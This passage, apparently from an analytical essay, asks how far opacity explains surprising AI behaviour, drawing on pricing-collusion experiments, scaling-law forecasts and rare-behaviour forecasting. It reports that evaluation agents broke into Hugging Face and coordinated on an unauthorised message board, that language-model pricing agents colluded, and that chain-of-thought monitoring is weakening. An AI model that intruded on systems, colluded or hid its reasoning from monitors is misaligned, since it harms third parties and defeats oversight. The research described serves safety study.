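- They followed all 225 starting positions. In 914 pairs, every position led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so the market would have recovered from any disturbance.
- They calculated the best possible strategy against each program's fixed table. It earned 17.5% more on average than the program's own strategy.
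- They put the programs in front of an opponent that cooperates until the first price cut and then charges the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% had undercut it.
- They matched programs from different training runs. On a scale from the competitive price (0) to the monopoly price (1), prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices are high because the programs never try the profitable strategies, not because punishment deters them. They also built tables by hand that contained a working punishment rule, which shows that the format could represent one.

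Both sides agree on some of the central facts. Calvano and colleagues had already reported that in 92% of sessions the programs returned to their long-run prices from every position, which they took as a sign that the programs resume cooperation after a breakdown. They had also matched programs with new partners and seen profits drop from 85% to about 20%, then partly recover with further learning. One of their arguments for real punishment was that after a small forced price cut, both programs cut further before recovering, which a system simply returning to rest would not do. This argument is weak, because programs that follow a table of 225 rows could pass through lower prices on the way back without any punishment.

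The disagreement over how good the learned strategies are is harder to resolve. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half the sessions each program was responding as well as possible to the other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found this in only one of their 1,024 pairs. They suggest that the earlier check covered gains from a single change but not from longer plans. They also stopped training after a fixed two million steps, unlike the original study. When they trained five pairs by the original stopping rule, the best strategy still gained 10.4%, but five pairs are too few to resolve the disagreement.

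The learning method also matters. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) found that faster programs that can set any price can reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods. In 36% of simulations, the learned responses made one-period price cuts unprofitable. In the others, undercutting typically gained only hundredths of a percent. This is evidence that some programs learn real punishments, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso consider the one-period test too easy to pass.

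Small changes in exploration can also remove the effect. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) cites a finding by Abada and Lambin that high prices disappear if the programs explore by trying the competitive price instead of a random one. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) adds that enough random exploration has the same result, and that there is little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that high prices need not come from either threats or mistakes, because a firm commits itself to future responses simply by deploying an algorithm, and this commitment can be enough to raise prices.

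These researchers could read every cell of the programs' tables, yet after six years they still disagree about why prices are high. White-box access did allow exact checks, such as following all 225 positions, and the resulting account helped with prediction. If high prices depend on the programs having explored only a small part of their tables, larger tables should lower prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of prices from 15 to 200 without lengthening the training, and the price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. Calvano and colleagues had seen a smaller drop with 100 prices, to 70% of the possible profit gain.

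### Language models that set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested language models in almost the same market. Each agent was a copy of GPT-4 that received recent prices and its own sales, wrote notes for its next turn, and chose a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating with the competitor.

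Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 periods, whereas Q-learning needs hundreds of thousands to settle. Prices were clearly higher, and sometimes above the monopoly level, when the instructions repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability than when they mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Agents given the first instructions also answered, when the researchers asked, that lower prices sell more, so ignorance of this effect cannot explain the difference. The main results held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

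Fish and colleagues describe the models as black boxes, but they could still test what influenced the models' behaviour. They reset a run to an earlier period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes, and let it choose again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised prices by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. The agents' written plans therefore affect the prices they set, although the erased notes may account for part of the change.

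Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, first used a simple economic model to predict what would weaken cooperation between such agents, and then ran the experiments with DeepSeek-R1, a model with public weights:

| Agents in the market | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
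| Two agents, one with less data on its rival | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The economic model correctly predicted that differences in patience and in data would lower prices. It contains nothing about how a language model works, so Keppo and colleagues could make these predictions even though the agents were opaque to them. However, the predictions gave only the direction of the change, and the jump with a third agent would have been hard to guess from the usual rule that more competitors mean lower prices.

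Readable tables and opaque language models both produced high prices in much the same market, so opacity is not necessary for this outcome. The comparison does not show how much opacity adds to the surprise, because the language models also differ from the tables in other ways. They were trained on a great deal of text about business, learn from a written history instead of a table, and respond to the wording of their instructions, any of which could matter more than opacity.

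### The July 2026 agent incident

The same difficulty is much greater outside the laboratory. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had coordinated over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in a summary of the same title that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, although each ran in a separate environment. Another account by an investigator, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident "absolutely wild".

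At least three things could have contributed to the surprise. The agents were large language models, which are opaque. They also exchanged information, so a method that one agent found could spread to hundreds of others. And the evaluation was less isolated than its designers intended. This last problem resembles the booksellers' case, because people can understand each part of a system without knowing how the parts are connected.

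Researchers cannot tell from the incident how much each of these factors mattered, because they all occurred together and only once. To separate the factors, researchers could run the same agents with the channel closed to see whether they behave the same way alone. They could also run simple, readable programs with the channel open. METR's investigators, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI, could study what the agents had done and written, but not what they would have done under different conditions.

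Simulations let researchers change one factor at a time. Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory and left everything else the same, and Fish and colleagues replayed the same moment with different notes. Keppo and colleagues note that data from real markets would rarely let them vary one difference between firms at a time. A case report can still be enough if the rules are very simple. Eisen had no control group, but he could check his explanation of the book prices against the next day's price to within a few dollars.

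Simulations have the opposite weakness, since they include only the interactions their designers provide for. Fish and colleagues deliberately let their agents affect each other only through prices. They mention a later experiment by Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. The designers of the July evaluation assumed that its agents were isolated, and a simulation based on that assumption would not have included a message board.

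## Observations of large language models

Large language models are opaque even to their developers and continue to surprise them. But developers have also made accurate forecasts about these models without being able to explain how the models work. Comparing the successful forecasts with the failed ones gives some idea of how much opacity contributes to the surprises.

### Abilities that appear with scale

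Wei and colleagues introduced the term "emergent ability" in 2022 and collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than guessing at a task and a larger one suddenly did much better. In many of these tests, nobody had trained the model for the task. The testers wrote a few solved examples followed by a new question, and the model continued the text.

| Ability | Model family | Size at which it appeared |
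|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion parameters |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering truthfully on a test designed to mislead GPT-3 | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Solving maths word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion |

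The size at which an ability appears can differ between model families. On a broader arithmetic test, GPT-3 began to succeed at 13 billion parameters, but Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. Wei and colleagues expected that better training data would give smaller models some of these abilities.

Some training methods also seemed to work only above a certain model size. Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones. A developer who had tried the method on small models would have had good reason to abandon it. Other researchers soon got the same benefit from smaller models with a different design.

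Extrapolating from the smaller models' test scores would not have revealed these abilities. But that is only one method of prediction, and it does not involve looking inside the models. A different measurement might have shown early signs of them.

### The choice of score

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common score, exact match, gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of an exact match is *p*¹⁰:

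| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Accuracy per token improves steadily, but the exact-match score stays near zero for the first three rows and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scores, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the model rates the right option highest. As *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises their case, the probabilities of individual tokens follow a smooth and predictable curve as models grow. Similarly, the linear student that Levi and colleagues trained seemed to jump because its accuracy depended on a threshold.

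Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. For six of their BIG-Bench tasks, they also measured the loss and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were no better than chance. But they thought scoring was at best a partial explanation, since abilities also appeared suddenly on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right.

Multiple-choice tests can also hide progress. Suppose three successively larger models give the right option probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, while one wrong option always gets 0.35. All three models answer incorrectly. The next model gives the right option 0.4 and answers correctly, although the increase is no larger than before. Forecasting this change would require predicting the probabilities of both the right option and the wrong one.

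Changing the score after a jump explains the jump but does not predict it. Wei and colleagues point out that they could not tell from their loss measurements at what size an ability would appear. Researchers can use the new score to make a forecast only if they choose it beforehand and extend its trend. A researcher who had seen accuracies per token of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 could have guessed, without knowing how the model works, that 0.8 would come next and that exact matches would rise to about 11%.

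The jump may still matter to users. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number does not reach the intended recipient. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a model's usefulness can change suddenly without a sudden change in the model itself, which makes the jump less mysterious.

The curves also cannot show whether language models are emergent in Krakauer and colleagues' sense. A model's test scores could rise sharply or smoothly whether or not a shorter description of the model exists at a larger scale.

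### Variation between training runs

According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, continuous scores smooth out some jumps in performance, but others persist as differences between training runs. Rosie Zhao and colleagues argued for this explanation in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained many small models that differed only in their random starting choices, and tested whether the models could handle longer sequences than any in their training data. The runs fell into two groups, those that succeeded and those that failed.

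Suppose the share of successful runs rises with model size, from 5% to 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%. Someone who trains many models of each size will see the average improve gradually. Someone who trains one of each will probably see failures at the two smallest sizes and successes at the two largest, and may conclude that the ability appears at a particular size. Another person who does the same could reach a different conclusion. Zhao and colleagues also found signs of this pattern in larger language models' scores on the 57-subject exam.

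This fits the finding in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that the same ability can appear at different times in otherwise identical runs. It also suggests that abilities in leading models are hard to forecast partly because training is too expensive for developers to repeat a run dozens of times and measure how often an ability appears. Repeated runs would let them estimate that probability even if they understood nothing about the weights. To predict which runs will succeed, they would need something more, such as equations like those that Saxe and colleagues solved for linear networks.

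### Forecasting the loss

Developers have been much better at predicting a language model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of *q*, the loss for that token is −ln *q*, and researchers average this over many tokens. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of about 0.69, and 1/4 gives about 1.39.

The scaling law that relates the loss to computing power, *C*, typically has the form

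*L*(*C*) = *aC*⁻ᵇ + *c*

where *a*, *b* and *c* are constants that researchers estimate from small models. The constant *c* is a floor, since some of what people write is impossible to guess. Suppose the floor is 1 and three models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power have losses of 2, 1.8 and 1.64. The part above the floor is 1, then 0.8, then 0.64, so it shrinks by a fifth with every tenfold increase. At a million units it should be 0.64 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.26, for a total loss of 1.26.

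OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how the company predicted the model's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI fitted a curve relating loss to computing power, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It made the forecast shortly after the main training run began, without using any of the run's partial results, and the forecast was accurate. OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power.

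GPT-4 was opaque to its developers before and after this forecast, so opacity alone does not make a system unpredictable. But the forecast succeeded only at a coarse level, because loss is an average over many tokens. OpenAI warned in the same report that some abilities remained hard to predict. One example was judging whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Larger models had been getting worse at this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

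### The break in 2026

The loss itself later began to fall faster, which its recent history gave little reason to expect. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of models going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitting two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, plotted by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

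Perplexity, the measure in Pachocki's title, is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. It fell by about 2% a year at the old rate and falls by about 14% a year at the new rate.

The exact size of the break is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

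One possible source of error is the way models divide text into tokens, which OpenAI changed with GPT-4o in 2024. If a passage has a total loss of 100, the average loss per token is 1 when the passage has 100 tokens and 1.25 when it has 80. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, models that use fewer, longer tokens would look worse than they are. That would make the trend before 2026 look too flat and exaggerate the break.

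Scaling laws could still hold even if the break is real. They relate loss to computing power for a given training method, while METR's lines relate loss to the date. In the example above, each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by less than the one before (0.2, then 0.16, then 0.128), so with steady growth in computing power, loss should fall more and more slowly. A faster fall suggests that OpenAI increased its computing power more quickly, found better methods, or both.

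*gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, offers a similar explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then solved its problems and released a backlog of improvements at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. gw treats this as the default explanation, not as established fact. Figures from Anthropic give it some support. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change was smaller, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

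If gw is right, outsiders missed the break because they did not know when a company would fix its training problems and buy more computing power. Being able to explain every weight in OpenAI's 2025 models would not have helped them foresee it, because what they lacked was knowledge of people's plans and of research that had not yet succeeded.

### From loss to ability

A forecast of a model's loss is useful only if people can infer the model's abilities from it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. He adds that the loss does not reflect the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good answers and adjust its weights accordingly.

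Training after pretraining can greatly affect a model's capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz likewise sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separate them. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and from models that reason before they answer.

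Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026) compares reasoning models with public weights that have the same loss but different release dates. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a wide uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov does not know whether the result applies to closed models. If it does, someone who could predict the loss perfectly would still miss about half the improvement.

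Conversely, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in 2026, but the capability indices showed no matching break. METR researchers suggested on 5 December, according to Techkoll's summary, that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, which can raise test scores without changing the loss much. If OpenAI's models varied over time in how much they relied on each source of improvement, the loss and the indices need not change pace together. This is a hypothesis that the researchers formed after seeing the mismatch.

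Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This is hard to check, and OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming score shows that people can sometimes predict results on a test they have already chosen. But Yudkowsky's remark still points to a gap between predicting a model's loss, which is an average, and predicting which abilities the model will have at that loss. A full explanation of how training produces abilities might close that gap, and so might a large enough table of past losses and abilities, at least for skills that somebody has thought to test.

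### Rare behaviours

Developers also need to predict behaviour that is too rare to show up in testing. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million, a test with 1,000 requests has about a 0.1% chance of finding one. Over a billion user requests, the model will give about a thousand dangerous answers.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, presents a method for predicting rare behaviours. The researchers estimate the probability that a request will produce the behaviour, which can be tiny, rather than recording only whether it does. They found that as they test more requests, the highest of these probabilities grows, and its logarithm follows a power law.

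Suppose that the most dangerous of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁹ of producing the behaviour, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase, we get:

| Number of requests | Exponent | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million |
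| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

In this example, a developer could tell from 1,000 requests that the dangerous answer was likely to become a problem at a million requests, even without ever having seen it. Jones and colleagues successfully forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

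The method treats the model as a source of probabilities and requires no explanation of how it produces them. Because of this, someone has to name the behaviour first, and it may be one that nobody has thought to name, as with the broad misbehaviour that followed training on insecure code. The test requests must also resemble those that users will send, and a user who deliberately searches for a way around the model's safeguards does not send typical requests. Finally, the method predicts how bad the worst request will be but does not identify that request. Knowing the mechanism behind a behaviour could help with all of these limits. Gao and colleagues, for example, learned from their account of the bracket circuit what kind of text would make their network fail.

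### Forecasts by outsiders

People outside the companies have mostly tried to predict how fast AI as a whole will improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked such forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of results:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
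| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

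Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had thought there was a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like the one in the last row by December 2027. But he and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

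Nearly all of these errors were in the same direction, which suggests a mistake in method, since unpredictability alone should produce errors in both directions. Todd identifies two mistakes in his own forecasts. He was unsure whether a speed-up that began in 2024 would last, so he often assumed something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also did not appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. A score that doubles at regular intervals goes from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%, while extending the first step as a straight line gives only 10% by then. Correcting these mistakes did not require a better explanation of how the models work. Todd says that he had corrected both by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

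The company leaders' better record could mean that access helps. They don't understand their models' weights much better than other experts do, but they know about unreleased models and future plans, so their advantage would come from secrecy rather than the deeper kind of opacity. Their record could also be luck, since they have commercial reasons to sound optimistic, and optimists will look like the best forecasters when progress is unusually fast.

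Todd's comparison has its own weaknesses. He chose which forecasts to discuss and scored only five formal forecasts of his own, three of which fell within his stated range. All the forecasts cover the same 18 months, so one unexpectedly good period could account for most of the errors.

### Following a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and people or other programs can check this text for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) considered this a valuable opportunity for AI safety, though an imperfect one because some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. They warned that the ability to monitor models this way may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their choices affect it.

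In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. It found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report, earlier models working without written steps could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student up to about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do so with problems that would take the student about 40 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of the models' speed.

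The models have therefore become harder to follow as they have become more capable, but not all their behaviour has become harder to predict. If a model reliably solves a type of problem, anyone who knows the right answer can predict the model's answer, even without seeing its reasoning. An agent's actions during a long task are harder to predict this way, because there may be no single right course of action. Written reasoning can reveal the agent's plan before it acts, so an observer who sees only the actions gets less warning.

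Written reasoning also does not make a model transparent. The text is part of the model's output, and Levy and colleagues found that readers were poor at telling which sentences in it mattered to later ones. When a model stops writing out its steps, observers lose partial evidence about a system they already could not fully explain.

### The missing comparison

No transparent model matches the leading large language models. Researchers therefore cannot separate the effect of opacity on behaviour from the effects of size, training data and use by observation alone.

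The forecast of GPT-4's loss does not show whether a transparent model with the same abilities would have been easier to predict in other ways.

Models with public weights are still opaque, because nobody can fully explain those weights. Weight-sparse models like those of Gao and colleagues are closer to transparent, but they need so much computing power that a sparse copy of a leading model is not yet feasible. A more practical experiment would have forecasters predict one model's behaviour twice, first from its outputs alone and then also using what researchers have learned about its internal workings. This would keep the model's size, training and abilities the same, but it could measure only how much a partial explanation improves predictions.
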